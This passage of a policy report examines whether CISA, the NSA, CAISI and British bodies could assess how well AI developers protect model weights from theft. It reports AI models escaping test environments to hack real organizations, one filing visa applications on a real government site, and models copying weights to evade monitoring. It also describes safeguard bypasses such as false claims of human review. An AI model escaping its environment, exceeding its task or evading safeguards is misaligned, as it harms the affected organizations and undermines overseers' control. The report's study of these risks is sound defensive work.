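Much of this skill would apply to testing an AI developer's defenses. An attacker seeking the weights may well start with an employee's laptop, and CISA's team knows how to get from there to an administrator's account. The team could test whether the security staff respond to alarms. It could also look for a way in through the cloud provider at the rented site, much as it reached the federal agency's partner.

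SILENTSHIELD gives much less evidence about the last part of the route. The team's goal was to take over a Windows domain and find paths to other networks. At a developer, the team would have to find the weights, get past the protections around them and move a harmless file of similar size out past the limit on outbound data. That takes an infrastructure engineer's knowledge, and the published exercise involved business servers and office computers, not a training cluster.

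The federal agency was also an easy target. CISA says the first phase succeeded with publicly known techniques, so the exercise does not show how the team would do against a well-isolated network. The team got stuck between the Solaris and Windows systems until someone opened a deceptive email. CISA thought a real attacker could probably have continued by guessing more passwords or buying stolen ones, but a developer near RAND's fourth level should have far fewer weak passwords. If CISA's team failed to reach the weights at such a company, it would be hard to tell whether the defenses were strong or the testers lacked the right knowledge.

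These gaps seem fixable. CISA could add machine-learning infrastructure engineers to the team, and the developer could give testers its design documents and a starting point inside the protected area, as RAND recommends. Without these changes, a CISA exercise would test the company's wider defenses well, but would be less effective at testing the protected area that holds the weights.

CISA would also need the company's consent. Federal law lets it search federal systems for weaknesses without notifying the agencies in advance or getting their permission, but this authority does not cover private networks. CISA does test organizations on request, and its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team assessment it carried out for a critical infrastructure organization that asked for one. A developer that agreed to a test could still keep it secret from most of its own defenders. The larger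 problem with requiring consent is that a company with something to hide would not ask for a test.

Capacity is harder to judge, because the SILENTSHIELD account gives neither the size of the team nor the number of exercises it can run in a year. The exercise took eight months, so a team running one at a time could finish three in two years. By that rough estimate, testing five developers once a year would take more than three such teams full time, in addition to CISA's work for federal agencies. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* reported in April 2026 that the Trump administration had cut the agency's funding and staff. By September, the agency was about to fill hundreds of vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

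### Whether CISA is the right agency

*Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, an April 2023 memo for a Georgetown University class, argued that CISA should address the harm that powerful models might do to infrastructure and also help prevent their theft, because a company doesn't bear all the harm when its model is stolen. The memo proposed that CISA hire Protective Security Advisors with experience in AI model security, cloud providers or semiconductors, or else set up a dedicated task force. It also recommended that CISA compile past cases of theft, bring AI companies into its information-sharing programs, and work with NIST on methods such as hardware that limits the flow of data. CISA and other agencies could then require federal bodies that hold large models to use those methods.

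In an introduction added for online publication, the student author wrote that the work had been rushed and that CISA had perhaps been the wrong client. CISA seemed to the student more concerned with what criminals would do with a stolen model, so the NSA, the FBI, Congress or the White House science office might be a better audience unless the government classified AI as critical infrastructure. The student still thought CISA should have some part in the policy process.

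A class assignment carries little authority, but later events support the doubt. Anthropic briefed CISA when it announced Mythos in 2026. But according to Axios, CISA would typically lead efforts to work out how such a model could help infrastructure operators defend themselves. That work is useful, but it would give CISA's staff little practice in judging whether Anthropic could keep the model from being stolen.

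The memo's hiring proposal would also conflict with CISA's job requirements. An engineer with ten years' experience building training clusters would not qualify under the September 2026 USAJOBS posting without experience in physical security and infrastructure protection. CISA could rewrite the requirements or hire such engineers as cybersecurity advisers. It might do better to put a few on a national team, since one specialist in each of ten regions would rarely see a frontier developer.

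CISA now has an occasion to make such changes. On October 26, 2026, it published a strategy called *CISA 2030*, and it will begin reviewing its core services and capabilities within 60 days, or by December 25. *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* (Coker, 2026) reports that a plan for carrying out the strategy and measuring results is due within 180 days, and a progress update within a year. According to *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries* (Pogorelec, 2026), the agency also intends to equip advisers across its ten regional offices and to lead national analysis on securing new technologies, including superintelligence. These plans could include work on model weights, although securing a technology can also mean making its products safe to use.

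The ten-page strategy largely reaffirms CISA's existing roles (Starks, 2026, *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*), and critics say budget cuts have left the agency short of staff for several of them. The strategy's priorities also fit model theft poorly. CISA plans to direct its help according to the likelihood and consequences of disruption (CircleID, *CISA Unveils 2030 Strategy to Shift U.S. Cyber Defense*), but copying a model's weights doesn't disrupt the developer's service.

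In the strategy's foreword, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wrote that even a strong defense may not keep every intruder out, so organizations must detect intruders quickly, evict them and keep critical operations running. That may prevent most of the harm to a water system, but an AI developer that evicts an intruder an hour after its weights were stolen cannot get the stolen copy back.

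## The NSA's security center and its guidance on theft by states

The NSA knows much more than CISA about how intelligence services get into well-guarded networks, because it breaks into foreign ones itself. It has a center for AI security and, since December 2025, a legal duty to write guidance on protecting AI technology from foreign states. But neither the center's mission nor the law requires the NSA to judge how well a particular company defends itself.

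### The center and its mission

General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's outgoing director, announced the Artificial Intelligence Security Center on September 28, 2023. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that the military and the intelligence agencies were buying and building more AI. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the center would develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks so that the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors could adopt AI securely. The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reported that the center would draw on foreign intelligence and sit inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the NSA works with private companies.

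These tasks mostly concern AI that the government uses. In 2024, Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, also saw a role for the center in protecting intellectual property, according to an account posted by the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

The center's present name, the Super Intelligence Security Center, reflects a change in the government's term for AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that an order of September 29, 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the preferred term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still use the old term. The NSA has switched, and it now claims decades of expertise in "SI" on the center's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, where "SI" must mean AI.

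On the same page, the NSA defines the center's mission as promoting secure AI within national security systems and the defense industrial base. National security systems are government networks that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work, and the defense industrial base is the companies that supply the military. If the NSA runs a copy of a company's model on a classified network, that copy is clearly within the mission, but the same weights on the company's own training cluster may not be, unless the company counts as a military supplier and the cluster counts as part of what it supplies. The NSA also states a wider goal of defending "the Nation's SI" and includes theft among the dangers, so it has some room to interpret its mission broadly.

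President Trump expanded the role of the NSA's AI security center on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA director and three other senior officials 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies and help secure the country's most advanced AI. The NSA is to work through the center. The help may include threat intelligence, personnel vetting, joint research, better physical and cyber security at data centers, and technical support "similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners". That wording suggests that the drafters did not see AI developers as already part of the defense industrial base.

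Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described the purpose as keeping advanced models from being stolen, copied or compromised. The only attack the provision names is distillation, but the memorandum defines AI security broadly enough to cover chips, servers, storage and the confidentiality of models. The center can therefore work with frontier developers that agree to it. The memorandum also permits joint "AI red-team exercises", although that phrase often means testing how a model behaves rather than trying to steal it. It doesn't require the NSA to decide whether anyone's defenses are adequate.

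### Section 6601 and the bill before it

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the center to develop guidance "to defend artificial intelligence technologies from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The section adds this task to the previous year's intelligence law and is part of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025.

The NSA director's guidance must cover three subjects. The first is vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially those specific to protecting it from theft or sabotage by states. The second is the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help a foreign state catch up or let it tamper with American systems. The third is strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover" from state cyber threats. These verbs come from NIST's general cybersecurity framework, and "recover" applies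 poorly to stolen weights.

The director may collaborate voluntarily with other agencies, researchers and companies, and may provide computing resources for the work. The director "shall publish" the guidance, but it may be classified or unclassified, and the director decides who should receive it. Congress set no deadline. A classified document that reached a few cleared employees at two companies would arguably satisfy the law.

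In June 2025, Representative Darin LaHood introduced an earlier and much more demanding bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook". Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly sponsored a Senate version, which would also have involved the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Commerce Department's AI testing center, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*. The House bill went to the intelligence committee the day LaHood introduced it and had not advanced five months later, according to Congress.wiki (2025).

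| Subject | House playbook bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves | States and other well-resourced actors | Nation-state adversaries |
| What they might take | Lists models, weights, architectures and core research insights | "Artificial intelligence technologies", with no mention of weights |
| Contact with developers | Review of their security documents, interviews, visits to their facilities | Voluntary collaboration, if the director wants it |
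| Outside research | Work with a federally funded center that has studied theft of AI models by states | Optional |
| Government's own role | Identify security levels that would need substantial federal involvement, and describe a secure government project | Not covered |
| Deadlines | Reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Optional |

The most important loss is the facility visits. By walking through several training clusters and asking engineers where the checkpoints go, NSA staff would have learned things that intelligence reporting could not teach them. The bill's description of the outside research center also fits RAND, so the agency would have worked with people who had already spent years on the problem. Still, the playbook would have been general advice, since the bill did not require the NSA to grade individual companies. Its sponsors also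 specified that identifying levels that need federal involvement would not authorize any regulation.

If the bill had become law on the same day as section 6601, its final report would have been due on September 14, 2026, with a public version.

### Whether the guidance exists

No unclassified guidance under section 6601 was publicly known by early December 2026, almost a year after the law passed. The NSA may have sent a classified version to selected companies, so the lack of a known unclassified version is only weak evidence that no guidance exists. Developers without access to classified material, however, probably have none to use.

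The agency has published plenty of other advice on AI. In December 2025 the NSA and its partners released principles for using AI in industrial control systems. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* summarized the NSA's March 2026 guidance on AI supply chains, which warned about risks such as poisoned training data. In April the NSA (2026) joined Australian and other agencies in advising on AI agents. In June it posted a joint statement in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, described how AI is changing cyber risk. These documents are mainly for organizations that use AI or have to defend against it.

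The closest precedent is the NSA's April 2024 guidance, which advised organizations to encrypt model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores them separately from the data, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024). This is sound advice for weights stored on a disk, but it does little for weights that a server has decrypted and loaded into its chips to answer customers. The guidance was also meant for military suppliers and owners of national security systems running AI built by others, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *NSA releases new guidelines to boost AI system security*.

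Even with better guidance, someone would still have to assess each developer's defenses. Suppose the NSA advised developers to keep outbound traffic from a training cluster below a small, stated fraction of the model's size. The hypothetical developer in the sample assessment could adopt that rule in good faith but overlook a maintenance connection that bypassed it. An assessor would have to find the connection, measure how much data it could carry and decide whether the company had understood the advice.

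Writing the guidance could help train such people if it involved studying real clusters. NSPM-11 also orders the NSA and the intelligence agencies to develop standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems used in national security, including high-security ones. Those methods might later be useful at private companies.

### What the NSA could judge

One argument for relying on the NSA is that its staff break into foreign networks themselves, so they know which defenses delay them for months and which they can ignore. The NSA also collects intelligence on other countries' operations and holds a good deal of the secret evidence on how leading states attack. It may know, for example, that a foreign service has compromised a supplier or found a way into a product that everyone else considers safe.

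The NSA also has recent experience with advanced AI. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quoted the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as wanting access to "all the models". The article also relayed a New York Times report that the agency was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

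How much the NSA learns about protecting weights from using a model depends on the kind of access it has. Defense One pointed out that the agency could use a model through a service the company controls or run a version in a government environment. Through the company's service, the NSA sees only the model's answers. If it holds a copy itself, its staff have to deal with storage, keys, administrators and outgoing traffic, which gives them some experience of the developer's problem of protecting the weights. Kosiba did not say which arrangements the agency has.

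In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) called the NSA the only federal agency with the technical skill and personnel to red-team top models. The Axios article cites no named source for this, and "only" is doubtful because the Commerce Department's testing institute also had Mythos Preview by April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). However, having the model does not show that the institute could test it well.

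Even if VandeHei is right, red-teaming a model evaluates the model's capabilities. Testers might check whether it can find an unknown flaw in a web browser, or whether a user can persuade it to ignore its restrictions. They could do this without learning how the company protects the model's weights, including where it keeps backups. Executive Order 14409, signed three days before NSPM-11, likewise has the NSA measure models' hacking abilities, not developers' defenses.

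VandeHei's own reporting suggests that the NSA is not checking those defenses thoroughly. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. He added that the labs secure and police themselves. The officials would have had less reason to worry about theft if they had inspected the companies and found them safe, so they may have known the defenses were weak or not known how good they were.

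The ten questions in the sample assessment give a rough idea of what the NSA could judge. An intelligence operator was best placed to answer two, on stray signals and detection, and could help with five others. For the remaining three, on staff access, stored copies and the outbound limit, knowledge of the company's systems matters more than knowledge of foreign spies.

The NSA might send a team with its own site, cyber and intelligence specialists but nobody who has run a training cluster. Under the sample assessment's assumptions, which include an even spread of flaws and 80 flawed sites in 100, this team would catch the flaws covered by five of the ten questions. It would give clean reports to 40 flawed sites and 20 sound ones, so 67 percent of its clean reports would be wrong. The figure would be 44 percent for the team with an infrastructure engineer in place of the intelligence operator.

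The comparison is unfair to the NSA because it assumes that attacks are spread evenly across routes. A foreign service chooses its route, and it may well choose one that only another intelligence service would recognize. In that case, the comparison understates what the operator contributes. But the calculation shows why a team of excellent hackers would still need infrastructure engineers.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the NSA has enough of them. Kosiba said that the agency has used AI for decades, and an agency of its size surely employs people who understand large computer clusters. But *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of comments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, includes a less encouraging description. In it, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described the government as a customer of technology it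 "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". People can learn to assess a system they could not have built, as bank examiners do, but they need time with it. The government may create some opportunities for that itself, since NSPM-11 also calls for a plan to commission high-security AI computing facilities and a test range.

### What the distillation advisory reveals

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the government's most detailed public account of such distillation. It is also the best public evidence of what these agencies understand about attempts to copy American models, although it covers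 copying through the models' answers rather than theft of their weights.

The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with their government's awareness. The agencies say the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and send requests through "transfer stations", gray-market relays that hide a customer's location. When a provider blocks one route, software automatically switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers in case the provider has started to spoil them.

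Some of this information seems to come from inside the Chinese operations. An American developer can see a burst of suspicious requests, but would find it harder to see how the customer tests the answers. The developers had found much of the rest themselves. Lawfare reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disclosed distillation attacks in February, seven months before the advisory, and that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

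The advisory also contains mistakes that someone close to the field should have caught. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. By their own account, R1 came out in early 2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3, but that would still not fit the dates they gave. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody needs a transfer station to reach because OpenAI lets anyone download its weights. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that whoever compiled the lists did not know the models well.

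The advisory makes practical recommendations, which are to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, subtly degrade the answers sent to suspected distillers, and share warnings between companies. These measures would do nothing against a dishonest employee. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The advisory is therefore decent evidence that the agencies can track what foreign companies do, but it provides almost no evidence that they can examine an American company's internal defenses.

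### Leaks, break-ins and secret findings

The NSA has lost some of its most valuable secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a very large number of classified documents and gave some to journalists. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, and the next year the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread to computers around the world. A developer might question whether to take the agency's advice, or to give the agency a full description of where its model weights are and how to reach them.

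Guarding secrets and assessing other people's defenses are different jobs, and an organization that has investigated an insider like Snowden should know more about insider risk than one that has never had to. The concern about giving the NSA a description of a company's defenses is harder to answer. The NSA could reduce that risk by having its assessors work at the company and leave their detailed notes there, but they would still take a summary back to Fort Meade and remember much of what they saw.

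Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, raised a more recent objection. At a hearing on June 11, 2026, he said he had learned from General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, that Mythos got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* explains that the break-in was part of a controlled exercise. It cites the Associated Press for Warner's remark, and Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* cites The Economist.

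This is a senator's account of a private conversation. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traced how social media users stripped away the context and noted that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release. In the remark, Warner did not specify which systems he meant, what access Mythos started with or what counted as breaking in. Breaking in would mean much less if the model started with an administrator's password than if it started outside the network.

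If the account is roughly right, it reflects poorly on the NSA's defenses but not on its ability to assess security, because the point of a test is to find such weaknesses before an enemy does. It would also show that the government has a fast new way of testing networks, which the NSA could offer to developers. But RAND's highest security level borrows from the protection of Top Secret material. If systems built to government rules were breached within hours, an assessor could not treat compliance with those rules as proof that a developer's weights were safe.

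Secrecy about findings is another problem. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's tests of models' hacking abilities are classified, and developers might not learn the results, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark that decides its model's status. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, cited reports that the government had told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its findings.

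If the NSA treated assessments of defenses the same way, they would be of little use, because a company can't fix a weakness that nobody will describe to it. The agency could get around this by clearing a few of the company's engineers to read the findings, or by telling the company to replace a supplier without revealing how it learned of the problem. Keeping the details from the public is also sensible, because they would help a thief. But outsiders then couldn't check how often the NSA misses a serious flaw, so they wouldn't know how much to trust a report that finds none.

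The NSA's two jobs can also conflict over software flaws. Before the Shadow Brokers published the tool behind WannaCry, the agency had reportedly exploited the underlying Windows flaw for years without telling Microsoft. Suppose its assessors find an unknown flaw in the firmware of chips used by both an American developer and data centers in China. If the NSA reports the flaw to the manufacturer, the Chinese operators will get the repair too. If it keeps quiet, it may gain a way into their data centers, but the American developer will remain exposed.

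The government has an interagency process for weighing such cases, but it permits the agencies to keep a flaw secret. Even then, the NSA could sometimes protect the developer, for example by advising it to isolate the component without saying why. The NSA also does not always favor secrecy. VandeHei reported that after the NSA heard about the companies' progress on encryption, it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and issued specific guidance. A developer would still want a written promise that its assessors would not approve a system they knew how to break.

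### Trust after the Anthropic dispute

All of this depends on companies giving the NSA access. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has been fighting one of the leading developers in court. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law unconstitutional.

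The designation makes candor risky, because a developer that admits to a weak vetting program or a forgotten copy of its weights is giving that information to a department that could use it against the company in a contract dispute. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include preventing suppliers from disabling or altering a system that the military relies on. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence, but a company that wanted lasting help with security would have reason to prefer a firmer arrangement. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argued in his half of the comments with Nguyen that the memorandum's main problem was the gap between its words and what people believed the administration would do.

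Relations have not broken down completely. Defense One reported that the NSA obtained exceptions that let it use Anthropic's models despite the dispute, and Anthropic was among the companies that told the agency about the encryption work. But in these cases the company gave the agency a model or a warning. An assessment would require Anthropic to open its network to the agency's staff, a much larger concession.

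The NSA also wants the newest models for its own operations, and parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a separate dispute over export controls. An assessor that depends on a company's product may hesitate to write a report that delays the next version or damages the relationship. Anthropic could reasonably supply the NSA with a model and still refuse to show the agency's staff where every copy of the weights is.

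## Government AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain

Two government institutes, CAISI in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute, employ machine-learning specialists and test new AI models, often before public release. Their staff know much more about AI than a typical site adviser, but they mainly test what models can do, not how well anyone guards them.

### Testing a model and testing its protection

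In one possible test of the hypothetical developer's 1-terabyte model, evaluators connect the model to a mock corporate network and tell it to take over the main server. It succeeds in six of ten attempts. In a second possible test, a red team starts with an ordinary engineer's account on the developer's real network and tries to send out a 1-terabyte file of random numbers, which the developer stores and guards exactly as it does the weights.

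If the company left copies of both files on a public server, the model would still succeed six times in ten, because its weights wouldn't have changed, but the red team could download its file. If the company instead replaced the model with a much weaker one of the same size, the score on the mock network would fall, perhaps to zero, while the red team's task would be as hard as before. Because each result can change without affecting the other, a capability evaluation can't replace a defense assessment.

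Institutes also test safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes earlier work in which CAISI and Anthropic found ways around the company's safeguards. These included claiming that a human had already reviewed the request and swapping some of its characters for others. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses, which makes the public service safer. But someone who has stolen the weights doesn't need such tricks, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing.

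Some capability evaluations closely resemble tests of how well model weights are protected. RepliBench, which the British institute published in April 2025, includes tasks in which a model tries to copy weights out of a simulated company's systems. Models at the time could do this when the simulated security was simple. But the institute built the systems itself, so assessors can infer little about a real developer's network from the results unless they know how closely the simulation resembles it.

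Capability evaluations can still help a company decide how much protection a model needs. A model that finds serious software flaws is more valuable to steal than one that doesn't, so it needs stronger defenses, and someone then has to check that those defenses work.

### CAISI's agreements and staff

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

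Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do related research. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, or about two a month since the first agreements. CISA's red team, by contrast, spent eight months on one federal agency's network. The two kinds of work are hard to compare, but a body set up to test models at CAISI's pace would have to work very differently to assess companies' defenses.

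Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can see everything the models can do. CAISI's agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI therefore already has a way to work with people who have access to classified information.

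NIST's announcement describes access to models but doesn't mention inspecting the networks or buildings where developers keep the weights. It also gives no figures for CAISI's staff. One appointment suggests what expertise CAISI has looked for. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became its director in 2026 but lost the job after four days. SecureWorld reported that White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. Such ties will be difficult to avoid, since the think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies.

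Even a strong machine-learning researcher may not be the right person to assess these defenses. Someone can spend years testing models through a company's online service without learning where a training cluster stores its checkpoints. In the sample assessment, an infrastructure engineer was best placed to answer five of the ten questions, and two of those five also required hardware experience. Some of CAISI's staff may have that background, but a record of 40 model evaluations doesn't show that they do.

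Some of CAISI and NIST's work is closer to the problem. Besides CAISI's proposed framework for data center security, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunctions. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to incidents. This work should teach its staff more about how developers run their systems, but they would also need practice on real clusters to judge whether a particular company meets a standard.

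### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the government's work on testing advanced models. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but CAISI has no role of its own.

The agencies had until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The Federation of American Scientists has objected that *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds no outside check on a director who both sets the standard and applies it.

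By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. This limited release, which may come before the public one, is partly meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory license.

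None of this involves examining how a developer protects its weights. The word "weights" doesn't appear in the order. Its opening policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later provision provides for inspecting or testing a developer's defenses.

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements seem meant to protect the company from carelessness or disloyalty among the people who receive its model. But the order doesn't set out the requirements or name anyone to check them. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, listed the handling of model weights among the matters still to be settled. A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise predicted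 that the government would work out safeguards for weights when it carried out the order.

Those safeguards may now exist, but the public can't see them. In August the White House announced that the framework was ready but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. A few days later the government answered a records request from Protect Democracy with 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

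The missing details matter most if the developer gives the government a copy of the model, because the government then has to guard it. If testers use the model through the developer's own service, the risk of theft hardly changes. Testing in a classified environment probably requires a copy, or at least a separate installation on approved machines, because classified networks are not supposed to connect to the internet.

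Suppose the hypothetical developer delivers its 1-terabyte file to an unclassified government test site for the full 30 days. Over an outbound connection of 1 megabit a second, 324 gigabytes could leave the site in that time, which is more than three copies of the model if a thief can compress it to a tenth of its size. Someone would have to notice that the connection was too fast. At the end of the 30 days, someone would also have to confirm that the site had deleted every copy, including automatic backups.

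A classified site should be much better protected. But if Senator Warner's account of Mythos getting into classified systems is roughly right, a developer would have good reason to ask for evidence of that. A version without safeguards would be an especially attractive target, because a thief could use it for hacking without retraining it.

### The October 2026 incident practices

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). In another case, Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and eventually filed 20 incomplete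 visa applications there.

Hoefer (2026) described the government's response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A new White House task force demanded that developers disclose such incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are models that can act on their own. Hale (2026) noted in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. CAISI tests both kinds, so the advice also fits its own work.

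NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers incidents from preparation to public reporting. It advises developers to give an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, to run it on machines that they discard afterward. Developers should route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably to a short list of approved addresses. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly, and have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

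Johnson reported that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and that they want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Chris Painter, president of the testing group METR, had told Congress that month that leading developers relied almost entirely on AI for such monitoring, because their tests produce more data than people can read.

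These practices mainly address AI agents that misbehave, not spies. The agencies define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. They exclude cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, and they treat an attack on a computer system as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A foreign intelligence service bribing an engineer to copy the weights would be a cybersecurity incident.

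One of the agencies' recommendations bears directly on theft. They advise developers to map and restrict the routes an agent could use to communicate without permission, especially any that would let it copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. An agent with a copy of the weights and some spare chips could operate outside the developer's view. The agencies also advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup, a sensible assumption about skilled human intruders too. An engineer who followed this advice carefully might well find the forgotten backup server or maintenance connection that a spy would use.

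The practices only partly protect a cluster from a foreign intelligence service. None of the detailed technical controls limits how much data may leave or mentions chip firmware or confidential computing. The hypothetical developer could put its rented site on the list of approved addresses, monitor the gateway, and still have a connection fast enough to copy the whole model out in minutes. A spy can also do things that an AI agent usually cannot, such as recruit the administrator who maintains the list.

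Even so, the document reflects a better grasp of the technology than the September advisory on distillation, which confused model names. CAISI's involvement may explain some of the improvement. The NSA (2026) recommended the practices to the industry and to defenders of military and other national security systems, so the three agencies evidently expect some of the same problems on government networks.

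However, the agencies recommend that independent auditors check developers' controls, and don't offer to do this themselves. Critics interviewed or published by CyberScoop, Johnson's publication, argued that OpenAI and Anthropic already depend too much on a few little-known research groups, including METR, and should use established security firms. Those firms know networks well, but they might have the same trouble with training clusters as an ordinary cyber assessor.

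### Britain's three bodies

Britain divides the relevant work among an AI institute and two bodies within intelligence agencies. The table's last column is a judgment based on the sample assessment.

| Body | Part of | Main work | Where it could help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests AI models and studies their risks | Serving software, the outbound limit |
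| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | GCHQ, which collects foreign communications | Advises on cybersecurity and helps with serious attacks | Networks, suppliers, stray signals, detection |
| National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) | MI5, the domestic security service | Advises on physical security and insiders | The building, staff vetting |

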